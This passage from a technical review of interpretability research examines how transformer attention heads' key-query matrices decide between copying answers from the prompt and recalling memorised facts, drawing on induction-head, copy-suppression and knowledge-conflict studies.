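This explanation is plausible for the classification task, since a model learns during training that lettuce is a plant. It does not work for the indirect-object task, where no learned fact determines the right name, so the model has to take it from the prompt in both versions. Other heads, such as the name-mover heads found in GPT-2, may copy the name without the strongest induction heads. So an answer that stays correct after induction heads are removed may still be copied from the prompt.

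The starting accuracies also make the comparison uneven. *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (Zhong, 2025), a talk on the same work, gives them for six models. All six answered every ordinary prompt correctly. With symbols, they scored 84 to 100 percent on the indirect-object task but only 45 to 90 percent on classification, where guessing would score 33 percent. A model can be much less certain of its answer and still choose correctly among two or three options, so perfect scores on the ordinary prompts could hide some damage.

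On longer problems, removing enough induction heads lowers accuracy almost as much with ordinary words as with invented ones. Song and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems with worked examples. Removing 250 of Llama-3-70B's induction heads lowered its accuracy from 89 to 51 percent on the ordinary problems and from 96 to 51 percent on a version with symbols for names and objects. Removing 250 random heads left accuracy at 87 and 94 percent. Accuracy fell sooner on the symbol version, where it was 61 percent with 150 induction heads removed, compared with 86 percent on the ordinary one. Song and colleagues suggest that the model needs to copy its own intermediate results, which it would have to do even when every word in the problem is familiar.

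### Copying when nothing can be memorised

In natural language tasks, stored associations can always contribute to the answer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) avoids this with a task made of random vectors. Each sequence consists of new, independent Gaussian vectors, followed by a query that is correlated with just one of them, at a random position. The model must output the vector that comes after the correlated one, possibly after a fixed linear transformation. No pairing recurs, and only its correlation with the query distinguishes the matched vector from the others.

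Transformers trained on this task developed a previous-token head followed by an induction head. In the main example, a two-layer model, the attention scores of both heads rose from near chance to almost 1 exactly when the loss dropped. The same pattern appeared in models with 2 to 32 layers and with sequences of up to 1,024 vectors. Several types of model without attention did much worse, even with 30 times as many training steps.

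The circuit also helped with other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot, a set of handwritten character images. The model reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the computation used by a model trained from scratch. Since the frozen layers had not been trained on any characters, they could not have contributed stored labels.

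Gonon and colleagues also analysed what M should look like in a simpler version, where the query is an exact copy of an earlier vector, the first layer is fixed as a perfect previous-token head, and training adjusts M directly. They prove that if training drives the loss to zero, and some further technical conditions hold, M grows without limit and its direction approaches that of a particular matrix. Of all the matrices that score the right position at least one point above every other position in all the training sequences, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. As M grows, the attention concentrates on a single position. In some simulations the direction of M matched this prediction well, but in others the cosine between the two directions remained between about 0.8 and 0.95, and it is unclear whether those runs were still converging.

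M = λI is one solution, as long as no other vector in the sequence overlaps the query as much as the matched one does. When λ is large, this matrix can focus attention sharply even though it has no dominant component. If the query is correlated with the matched vector through some other matrix C, the natural M is a multiple of C, and its spectrum depends on the statistics of the task. Real models train W_Q and W_K separately, and Gonon and colleagues leave open whether separate training would favour a matrix with a smaller sum of singular values, and possibly fewer components.

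### Matching a word is not yet copying it

The established spectral sign of copying, used by Elhage and colleagues, comes from the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E rather than from M. W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into scores for the next token. The full product describes how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is, roughly, a group of tokens that raise one another's scores, such as different spellings of the same word, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to copy. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with a direct inspection of their weights.

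Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues are not proof. Take a head acting on two tokens, with the matrix

[[−1, −4], [2, 5]].

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. Positive eigenvalues still mean that a head copies on average, because the eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries.

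The output-value side also matters for tracing how copying develops. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identifies training examples that strengthen induction heads. Its method worked less well when it measured induction only by the match made by M than when it also included what the head writes.

An attention head can match a token in the prompt without copying it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small mainly prevents copying. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's probability, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

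McDougall and colleagues examined the match in the weights by using the output vector of each token in the vocabulary as a query and the vectors of all tokens after the first MLP layer as keys. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the token's own key got the highest score. The match was much weaker when they used the tokens' input representations as queries, so it was not just the ordinary matching of identical tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output. M therefore matches the token the model is about to predict with the same token earlier in the prompt.

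The output-value product then reverses the effect. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose scores fall the most. On real text, this happened in 78 percent of cases where the head attended strongly to a token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this matching and suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, averaged over ordinary web text. They note that their idealised queries and keys do not fully represent how the head works in practice.

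Someone who examined only M would find an almost perfect detector of words from the prompt and could easily mistake head 10.7 for a copying head. Examining the output-value side would correct this mistake, because most of its diagonal entries are strongly negative and the sum of its eigenvalues should therefore be negative too. The query side of the match is the model's current prediction, however the model produced it. If a model recalls "Paris" from its weights and the word is also in the prompt, the same match could suppress a learned answer, which is one reason the head reappears in studies of fact recall.

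## How training settles between storing and copying

In small models, researchers can read every weight and follow what the key-query product M learns when both memory and copying would help. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a case. Most characters in its sequences follow one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, which are the same in every sequence, so a model can store them. For a few trigger characters, the next character depends on the sequence. For example, "a" is always followed by "b" in one sequence and always by "k" in the next, so a model can predict what follows a trigger only by finding its earlier occurrence.

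When all sequences used the same triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was still over 95 percent when the triggers also varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent.

### Which matrix stores which pairs

To find where the model stores each kind of pair, Bietti and colleagues simplified it. They froze the character and position vectors at random values, gave each layer a single trainable matrix in place of separate query and key weights, and used one matrix, W_F, as the feed-forward layer. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a matrix can hold a list of associations as a sum of outer products:

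W = α_1 a_1 b_1^T + α_2 a_2 b_2^T + …

Here a_1^T W b_1 is roughly α_1, while a_1^T W b_2 is close to zero because a_1 and b_2 are not a stored pair. Bietti and colleagues show that gradient descent produces sums of this form when a matrix has fixed input and output vectors.

Let e_k be the vector of character k, p_t the vector of position t, and P the output-value product of the first-layer head. The following matrices solve the task, and the trained matrices came to resemble them.

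| Matrix | What it stores | Association |
|---|---|---|
| M, first layer | p_2 p_1^T + p_3 p_2^T + … | Each position with the one before it |
| M, second layer | Sum of e_k (P e_k)^T over all triggers k | A trigger with the information that it came just before |
| Output matrix, second layer | One term per character | An attended character with the same character as a prediction |
| W_F | One term per pair of characters, weighted by log frequency | A character with its usual successors |

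The fixed pairs are in W_F, outside the attention heads. No matrix contains the pairs that change from sequence to sequence. The second layer's M holds only the triggers, but those are themselves learned. An induction head trained with fixed triggers worked only for those characters, while one trained with varying triggers responded to any repeated character.

The model learned the general character frequencies first. Bietti and colleagues froze some matrices for the first 300 steps to study the order in which the parts of the copying circuit are learned. The key-query matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned its associations. That matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly, because the right character was always somewhere in the sequence. The second layer's M was then easier to learn than the first layer's.

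M learns late because redirecting attention has almost no effect while a head's output is still close to zero. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) supports this order with a theoretical analysis in which the gradient of the key-query weights vanishes when all weights are zero, so these weights stay tiny while others grow towards a rank-one structure. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyses a recall task with noisy answers, in which the feed-forward matrix learns the noise while attention is still nearly uniform.

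### From stored matches to a spectrum

Bietti and colleagues did not measure the spectrum of the second layer's M, but the formula for M implies its shape. If the vectors e_k have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the vectors P e_k, the sum is already a singular value decomposition with one equally strong component per trigger. This is the flat spectrum described earlier for a head that matches unrelated words.

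Word vectors in a trained language model overlap, which changes the participation ratio. Suppose a head matches 50 words with strength 1, any two of their vectors have a cosine of 0.1, and the vectors P e_k overlap in the same way. M then has one singular value of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 and 49 singular values of 0.9. The participation ratio is about 4.5, compared with 50 without overlap, although the head stores 50 equally strong matches in both cases.

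The large component lies along the average of the 50 words and reflects what they have in common. It adds the same amount to the score of every position that follows one of them, so it cannot help the copying head choose between these positions. In this example, accurate copying depends on the 49 small components, which distinguish the positions from each other.

Flat spectra appear in trained weights when the data favour no direction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model to give the label of one item in a list of labelled items. All items and labels were new random vectors, so memorising them was useless. They prove that if the weights of their simplified model start at zero, 19 numbers are enough to describe them throughout training. Each number multiplies an identity matrix or a fixed matrix that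 links positions.

Only three of the numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. One of them multiplies an identity block in the second layer's M, so all directions within this block have equal strength. The block matches the item in question with the item stored at each label. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

The proof relies on data that look the same after any rotation, which is not true of text. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a similar pattern in attention heads trained on regression problems from random starting weights. Their key-query weights became diagonal, with nearly uniform entries.

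### A gate between memory and context

A model that has learned both routes also has to combine them. With varying triggers, the model of Bietti and colleagues often followed the induction head, but it tended to prefer the general frequencies when the copied character was already among their top predictions. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe such a choice as a gate:

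prediction = α × (in-weights prediction) + (1 − α) × (in-context prediction).

The in-weights predictor uses only the question and learns a separate answer for each one. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from prompt to prompt. Chan and colleagues prove that common gradient methods can train the gate to favour whichever predictor has had the lower loss on a given input.

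The theory explains why more data can turn copying back into memory. With C possible labels and n training examples of a question, the in-weights predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about

(C − 1)/2 × log(n)/n.

The in-weights predictor's excess loss shrinks towards zero with more data. Copying has a minimum loss that more data cannot remove, because some examples in the prompt carry other labels and the attention has limited sharpness. If there are ten labels, one of them correct 99.9 percent of the time, and half of the prompt's eight examples are irrelevant, copying has a loss of at least 0.13. This assumes the limit on sharpness that Chan and colleagues use to illustrate their bounds. The in-weights predictor has a loss of roughly 0.22 after 100 examples of the question and 0.04 after 1,000, so by then the gate should favour the in-weights predictor.

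Chan and colleagues tested this with two-layer transformers trained on five common and five rare classes. At test time they shifted the labels, so that a memorised label was wrong and only copying could succeed. With more training data, copying emerged and then faded, and it faded sooner for common classes. In between, the same model could recall labels from its weights and copy them from the prompt. When the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising difficult, copying did not fade.

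They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where certain people live. When the prompt placed a person in an invented city, the original model always answered with that city. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city instead. This is a very small test, but it suggests that storing a fact can weaken copying even when the prompt states the answer clearly.

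These experiments measured answers, so they do not show where a transformer implements the gate. The in-context predictor includes a matrix that compares items, much as M does, but the theory only limits the matrix's size and does not predict its components.

### A race between two circuits

Repeating an item makes a model's memory of it more accurate, while adding more distinct items slows memorisation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, varied the number of distinct items, K. Each item had a fixed label, and each prompt contained 100 labelled items followed by a copy of one of them without its label. A one-layer transformer could either memorise the labels in its MLP or use the attention head to find the matching item.

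The network memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when there were far more. Near that threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights mostly either memorised or copied, and few fell in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the network with a simpler one in which the MLP and the attention head contribute separately to the answer. They assumed that M is βI on the coordinates that describe items, so its spectrum is flat by assumption and β is the strength of every match. When β is zero, the matching item gets about 1 percent of the attention, and when β is 7, it gets about 92 percent. Early in training β grows at the rate

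dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β,

where N is the number of labelled items in the prompt, w is the strength of the head's output and c is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. As the MLP memorises, c falls and β grows more slowly. If the MLP finishes first, the network never learns to copy.

The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N, while the time needed to memorise grows roughly as K^0.7. The threshold in K should therefore grow as N^1.43, and Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. This agreement supports the idea of a race between copying and memorising, but it does not confirm that M is a multiple of the identity in the full network.

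The theory also explains how copying can later disappear. After the head has learned to copy, the MLP keeps memorising slowly. If training penalises large values of w, w shrinks as the MLP takes over. Nothing in this analysis shrinks β, so M could keep a strong matching pattern after the model has stopped copying. This is an inference from the equations, and Nguyen and Reddy did not track the spectrum of M.

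*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, April 2026) studies two-layer transformers with an MLP in each layer. The data came from K tables, each giving the probability of moving from any of ten states to any other. Each sequence follows one table. A network can generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself, or it can recognise which training table produced the sequence and recall that table from its weights.

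They found two thresholds:

- Below about 94 tables, the networks went on to memorise them without forming an induction head.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 tables, they first generalised with an induction head and later memorised.
- Above about 7,000 tables, an estimate based on extrapolation, they should keep generalising however long they train.

The first threshold depends on how quickly the network learns to copy relative to how quickly it learns to store. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they gave the second MLP the identity of the table, it rose tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend on capacity, mainly how many tables the second MLP can retrieve. This helps reconcile the effect of learning speed with the older idea that networks generalise because they run out of room to memorise.

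The generalising network uses second-layer attention to match the current state with earlier occurrences of it and average what came next. Gibson and colleagues reduced the second layer's M to four numbers in a simplified model, and only the number for this match grew. The memorising network spreads its second-layer attention widely and averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector that identifies the table. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another table's sequence, the network predicted according to that table.

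In this task, strong content matching in the second layer's M is a good sign that the network generalises from the prompt. First-layer attention is less informative, because both the induction circuit and the final memorising circuit attend to the previous state. A lack of matching does not prove that the network memorises, because networks whose second-layer attention was forced to be uniform could still generalise when the residual stream was wide enough. These conclusions come mainly from attention patterns and interventions, since Gibson and colleagues did not decompose M into singular components.

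### Principal components learned one after another

Even when answers can come only from the prompt, M can learn directions that reflect the training data. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied regression problems in which each prompt contains pairs (x, y), followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. Each y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector. This vector changes with every prompt, so memorising it is useless, but the inputs x always vary more in some directions than others.

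Their model uses linear attention, which omits softmax. In the simplest case, each head has one key direction k_i, one query direction q_i and an output strength v_i. If b is the average of y times x over the pairs in the prompt, the prediction is

v_1 (b · k_1)(q_1 · x) + v_2 (b · k_2)(q_2 · x) + …

When training starts from small weights, the loss falls in abrupt steps separated by plateaus. At each step, the key and query of one head grow and align with the next principal component of the inputs, beginning with the direction of greatest variance. Learning a component takes time proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the variance along it, so a direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4. After m steps, the model solves the regression using only the first m principal components.

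When each head has one merged key-query matrix, the loss on the same task drops only once. When each head has more than one key and query direction, the loss curve has fewer clear plateaus, because once a head's output strength has grown, the head learns its remaining directions quickly.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the components learned first end up weakest. The variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt has 31 pairs. Their formula for the final weights gives the key-query product a singular value of about 1.7 in the first head and about 3.8 in the last. The order reverses because regression has to compensate for the smaller variance of the later directions. By contrast, in the high-dimensional spectral theory described earlier, the strongest directions emerge first and remain the largest.

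The stepwise order also depends on how training is done:

- In softmax attention, Zhang and colleagues again saw several drops with separate keys and queries and one with merged weights.
- With larger starting weights, the plateaus became shorter and eventually disappeared.
- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that all heads learn at the same time under an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates across directions.
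- In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the initial conditions fix the principal directions in advance, and training changes only their strengths.

### Corpus statistics in the key-query weights

The key-query matrix M also reflects the statistics of its training data when that data is text rather than the simple vectors used in regression. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training on natural text. In these formulas, three statistics determine M: how often one word directly follows another, how similar two words are in what comes before them, and which words tend to appear earlier in the same context.

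Together, these statistics give two words a high score if the earlier word helps predict what follows the current one. For example, an earlier "pond" can make "fish" more likely after "colourful". As in the "France" and "Paris" example, the predicted word need not appear in the prompt.

The formulas also give the same order of learning as Bietti and colleagues. After s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix has grown in proportion to sη, the value matrices roughly in proportion to (sη)², and the key-query matrices roughly in proportion to (sη)⁴. M is therefore very small at first, but its direction already reflects the text.

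Im and colleagues tested this on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned key-query matrices never fell below 0.999 during 100 epochs, so any clearly separated leading components must have been close to those of the corpus statistics. At ten times that learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs. The theorem covers only about the first five steps at the lower learning rate.

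A strong component of M can therefore represent an association from the training text, and its strength alone is no evidence of copying.

The evidence from a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, is less direct. Im and colleagues averaged the key-query products of all heads in a layer, expressed the result in terms of tokens, and compared its correlations with those in the formula. Agreement was strong early in training in every layer except the first. It then weakened over the first 512 steps, starting with the earlier layers, and individual heads diverged from one another sooner in a middle layer than in an early or late one. It remains unknown how much of these early associations survives in the leading components of a fully trained model.

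## What happens when the prompt contradicts learned facts

Researchers training a small model can choose data that make an answer possible or impossible to memorise. They can't do this with a large pretrained model, so they use prompts that contradict facts it has learned. Such a prompt is called a knowledge conflict. An example is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", where "Warsaw" is the learned answer and "London" is the copied one.

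Researchers have to count both the learned answer and the prompt's answer, because a model that stops giving "Warsaw" may not have switched to "London". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them stop giving the learned answer in over 60 percent of cases.

To find out which parts of a model decide between the answers, researchers change one part and check whether the answer switches. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives 0.6 of its attention to "London". They can intervene in four ways:

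- Doubling the head's output doubles everything it writes, including what it took from other tokens. Doubling its value vectors has the same effect.
- Doubling the attention weight on "London" after softmax doubles only what the head takes from "London". The weights then add up to 1.6.
- Raising the score of "London" before softmax shifts attention to "London" from the other tokens.
- Changing M also alters the head's scores for other pairs of tokens, in every prompt.

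Only a change to M tests its components directly, and researchers studying knowledge conflicts have almost always changed something else.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with false capitals, which gave almost 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the false capital in 26 percent of them and with the true one in 43 percent.

The researchers then measured how much each head pushed towards either answer. They passed the head's result through its output matrix, took its dot products with the model's output vectors for "London" and "Warsaw", and subtracted one from the other to get the head's direct effect on the choice. Over 200 prompts, some heads consistently pushed towards the memorised answer (memory heads) and others towards the one stated in the prompt (in-context heads).

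To test these heads, Yu and colleagues multiplied their value vectors by a constant, which changes a head's output but not its M or its attention weights. The largest effect came from multiplying the values of one memory head, head 7 in layer 15, by −0.7. The model then gave the false capital in 86.2 percent of prompts and the true one in only 4 percent. A factor of zero would have removed the head's output, whereas a negative factor reverses its sign. The experiment shows that this head can determine the answer, but not that it is necessary for recalling capitals.

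Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers giving the true capital to only 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also store facts.

Yu and colleagues also decomposed the memory head's output-value product and translated its leading write directions into words. Many of the words were geographical, unlike those for the in-context head. The memory head therefore seems to supply knowledge about places rather than a general preference for the truth. When they applied the same scaling to other kinds of facts, such as which company makes a product, the model gave both the memorised and the stated answers less often and invalid answers more often. Another memory head had a similar effect on capitals, but its directions were much harder to interpret.

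### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

A head can favour "Warsaw" without containing any information about Poland, by making "London" less likely. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, which re-examined three earlier studies, including the one by Yu and colleagues. Each prompt began with "Redefine", stated a falsehood (for example, that Australia's official language is Indonesian), and then repeated the sentence without its last word. They used only facts that the model stated correctly without the false sentence.

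In one experiment, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts when its attention weights were unchanged. Multiplying the post-softmax attention weight on the false answer by 5 in two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the number to 5,032, and multiplying it by 10 raised the number to 5,274. Multiplying it by 100 reduced the number to 70 because the model mostly gave neither answer. Moderate changes to random heads in the same layers had little effect.

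More attention to the false answer made the model less likely to repeat it. This makes sense for head 10.7, the copy-suppression head described earlier, because its output-value product lowers the probability of the words it attends to.

To test whether the heads suppress only falsehoods, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with the true one. Strengthening the heads now made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the true answer in less than 90 percent of cases with a factor of 5 and less than 70 percent with a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent with a factor of 10. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

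Some of the apparent recall was probably also copying, from the subject's name. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, this name contains the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of these prompts and 23 percent of the others. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30 to 40 percent in prompts where the subject's name doesn't contain the answer.

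The heads' roles also depended on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the false answer in questions about locations and the true one in questions about languages. Its average effect was close to zero, so a study that averaged over all questions could have overlooked it. Campregher and colleagues also decomposed the output-value products of such heads. The leading directions of head 24.5 corresponded almost entirely to words about English-speaking Commonwealth countries, and those of head 20.18 to places and languages. These directions describe the heads' output, but the researchers did not decompose M.

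### Forcing attention towards the passage

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, intervened one step earlier, on the scores that enter softmax. They wrote two sets of 1,000 questions, each question with a passage. In one set, the passage contained a plausible false answer, such as placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York, and the model copied it. In the other set, a dash replaced the answer, and the model answered from memory.

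They first identified the parts of the model that mattered in each set by replacing their outputs with those from a run on an unrelated passage and question. About 10 heads accounted for most of the effect on copied answers, compared with more than 30 for recalled answers. MLP layers were consistently important for recall.

The context and memory circuits appear to share more heads than Basu and colleagues imply when they conclude that the two overlap little. Of the 14 context heads they list for Llama-3-8B, 6 are also among the 83 memory heads, whereas a random selection of 14 from the model's 1,024 heads would include only about one memory head. The memory lists also include 4 of the 14 context heads in Phi-3 and 3 of the 14 in Vicuna-7B. One of the shared heads in Llama-3-8B, 17.24, is among those that attend most cleanly to the answer in the passage.

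They then took the questions that the model answered from memory and multiplied the highest score in the passage by 10 in every head of three important attention layers. This switched the answer to the one in the passage in 92 percent of cases. Removing the direct effect of the most important MLP layers on the output did so in 68 percent.

Multiplying a score by 10 is a drastic change. In the first section's example, the score of 3 for "France" would become 30, and "France" would get practically all the attention instead of 78 percent. The effect also depends on whether the score is positive or negative, which can change without affecting the attention weights. If 4 were subtracted from every score in the example, the weights would stay the same, but the score for "France" would be −1, and multiplying it by 10 would reduce the attention to "France". The experiment shows that these heads can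 make the model copy when they attend strongly enough to the passage. It is weaker evidence of what happens when there are two plausible answers, because the passages contained only a dash.

In the same study, when the model answered from memory, the head that normally locates the answer in the passage still attended strongly to the dash. M matched the right position, but the rest of the model outweighed the head's output. This observation may matter more for M than the previous one, because it shows that a strong match with the answer's position in the prompt doesn't prove that the model copied the answer.

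### A map of heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, ranked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how much more they contribute to copied answers than to recalled ones. Their method starts from the score of the chosen answer and works backwards through the network, assigning each head a share of that score. They averaged each head's share over questions where the model copied a false answer from a passage, then subtracted its average share over questions the model answered correctly without a passage. The 100 heads with the highest differences are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads.

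Across several question sets, removing all 100 heads of the relevant type reduced performance by 44 to 69 percent, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The separation was incomplete, because removing the in-context heads also noticeably reduced accuracy when there was no passage, although removing the parametric heads hardly affected answers from a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to the in-context heads that read the question, which they call task heads. Other in-context heads, called retrieval heads, fetch the answer.

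They used different interventions to test the two routes:

- For retrieval heads, they changed the attention weights. They inserted the title of a famous poem into a biography and raised these heads' attention to it. The model produced the title in 93 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent when they changed random heads.
- For parametric heads, they changed the output. They recorded a head's output on a statement about one person and inserted it into a question about someone else. The model then gave the first person's details in 39 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for random heads.

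The retrieval result resembles Basu and colleagues' result but is the opposite of what happened in GPT-2, where more attention to a word prevented the model from copying it. The difference comes from the output-value product, so a researcher who knows only where a head attends cannot predict whether it will promote or prevent copying.

### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged the division into memory heads and context heads more sharply in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. In their tests on facts from six domains, Gemma-2B's average accuracy was 78.1 percent without a conflict, 11.3 percent when the prompt included one false sentence, and 0.2 percent when it included a coherent passage supporting the falsehood.

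They then set the outputs of individual heads to zero while the model answered questions about capitals. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. By this test, all four are memory heads.

| Head removed | Change in probability of the false answer, one false sentence | Same change, coherent false passage |
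|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the longer passage, heads 9.3 and 13.5 acted as context heads. Li and colleagues call this mixing of roles superposition. They also found that the effects of removing heads are not additive. In prompts with a false passage, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the inputs to later heads, which can then behave differently.

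The table covers only four heads in one model, so it does not show how common such reversals are. Li and colleagues also found heads whose effects were consistent across all the conflict types. They recorded these heads' outputs in one run and added scaled copies in a second. This raised Gemma's accuracy to 75.3 percent with the false sentence and 73.4 percent with the passage, even though they selected the heads using only a few questions about capitals. Some heads therefore have stable roles, but researchers need several kinds of prompt to identify them.

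*Taming Knowledge Conflicts* also includes a small theoretical model in which M itself combines the two roles. Every prompt ends with the same word q, which calls either for copying whatever followed q earlier or for recalling a fact about a subject s. With P again standing for the output-value product of the previous-token head, the second layer's key-query product is

M = e_q (C_1 P e_q + C_2 Σ e_s)^T,

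where the sum runs over all subjects. The first term in the brackets matches the position after an earlier q, and the second matches any subject. Both share the query direction e_q, so M has only one principal component, and this component serves both copying and recall.

The output-value product then copies the word at the first position with strength C_3 and retrieves the subject's fact with strength C_4. When a prompt contains both an earlier q and a subject, the model copies if

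e^(C_1) C_3 > e^(C_2) C_4,

and recalls if the inequality is reversed. If C_1 = C_2, both positions get equal attention and the output-value product alone decides the answer. The model also shows how a head can switch roles without any change to its weights. If a researcher removes the previous-token head, P e_q disappears from the residual stream, so the second head attends only to the subject and becomes a pure recall head.

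Li and colleagues' proof that training can produce such a head relies on strong simplifications, including linear attention and orthogonal word vectors. Real heads process many different final words and would probably need more components. Still, the example disproves the general claim that each component of M must belong to one route.

In another theoretical study, *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the head that finds subjects for recall also has a simple key-query product. Its single component matches a separator token with the sum of all subject vectors. If this component is very strong, the head divides its attention equally among the subjects in the prompt and gives none to other tokens. A dominant component can therefore belong to either a recall head or a copying head.

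There may also be no special circuit for resolving conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between two learned answers and found that changing the heads most often involved had only modest effects. The paper suggests that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

### What tips the balance

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues reported how 31 unmodified models respond to changes in the prompt. Larger models generally preferred memorised answers, as Yu and colleagues had found. Yu and colleagues had also found that models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in the training data. This effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in some others, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

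Training after pretraining had inconsistent effects. On average, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models, while instruction training raised it by 21 points in the Ministral-3 models.

The wording of the question mattered even more. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 95 percent of cases when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of", but never when it continued with "What is the capital of".

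Adding irrelevant text also had large effects on copying. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of copied answers rose from 29 to 93 percent. When the same text came before the false statement, the share was only 41 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if induction heads simply favoured recent statements. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the added text reduced copying instead, by up to 39 percentage points. Coherent passages supporting the false statement increased copying in all 31 models.

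Qwen3-14B has the same weights whether a question begins with "What is" or "Of course", so each head's M has the same singular values and principal components in both cases. A measure computed from the weights alone therefore cannot show whether a particular answer is learned or copied. Such a measure might still describe a model's general tendency, but predicting individual answers requires information about how the components act on the prompt.

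Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed this prompt-dependent information directly. They averaged the residual vectors at a false answer when it appeared in a relevant sentence and again when it appeared in an irrelevant one, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction to add to the residual stream. They tested this on prompts whose false statements had almost completely prevented Gemma2-2B from giving the true answer. Adding 30 times this direction at the false answer, in an early layer, restored the true answer in 66 percent of cases on one set of questions.

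Moving the model from recall to copying took only a tenth of this strength and worked at several positions in the prompt. Moving it from copying to recall worked only at the false answer and made the model's text less fluent. Yu and colleagues had found the same asymmetry when they scaled an attention head. But changing the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and MLP layers, so this experiment cannot isolate M's contribution.

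### What these experiments allow one to say about M

M helps to choose between possible answers when all of them are in the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave models four example sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and asked for the label of a fifth. Disabling 12 heads lowered accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 percent. Swapping the labels shifted attention in these heads accordingly. In Llama-7B, attention to "foo" fell by 22 percent in the heads that promote "foo", and attention to "bar" rose by 91 percent in the heads that promote "bar". The content of the value vectors did not change correspondingly, so the switch seems to come mainly from the key-query match.

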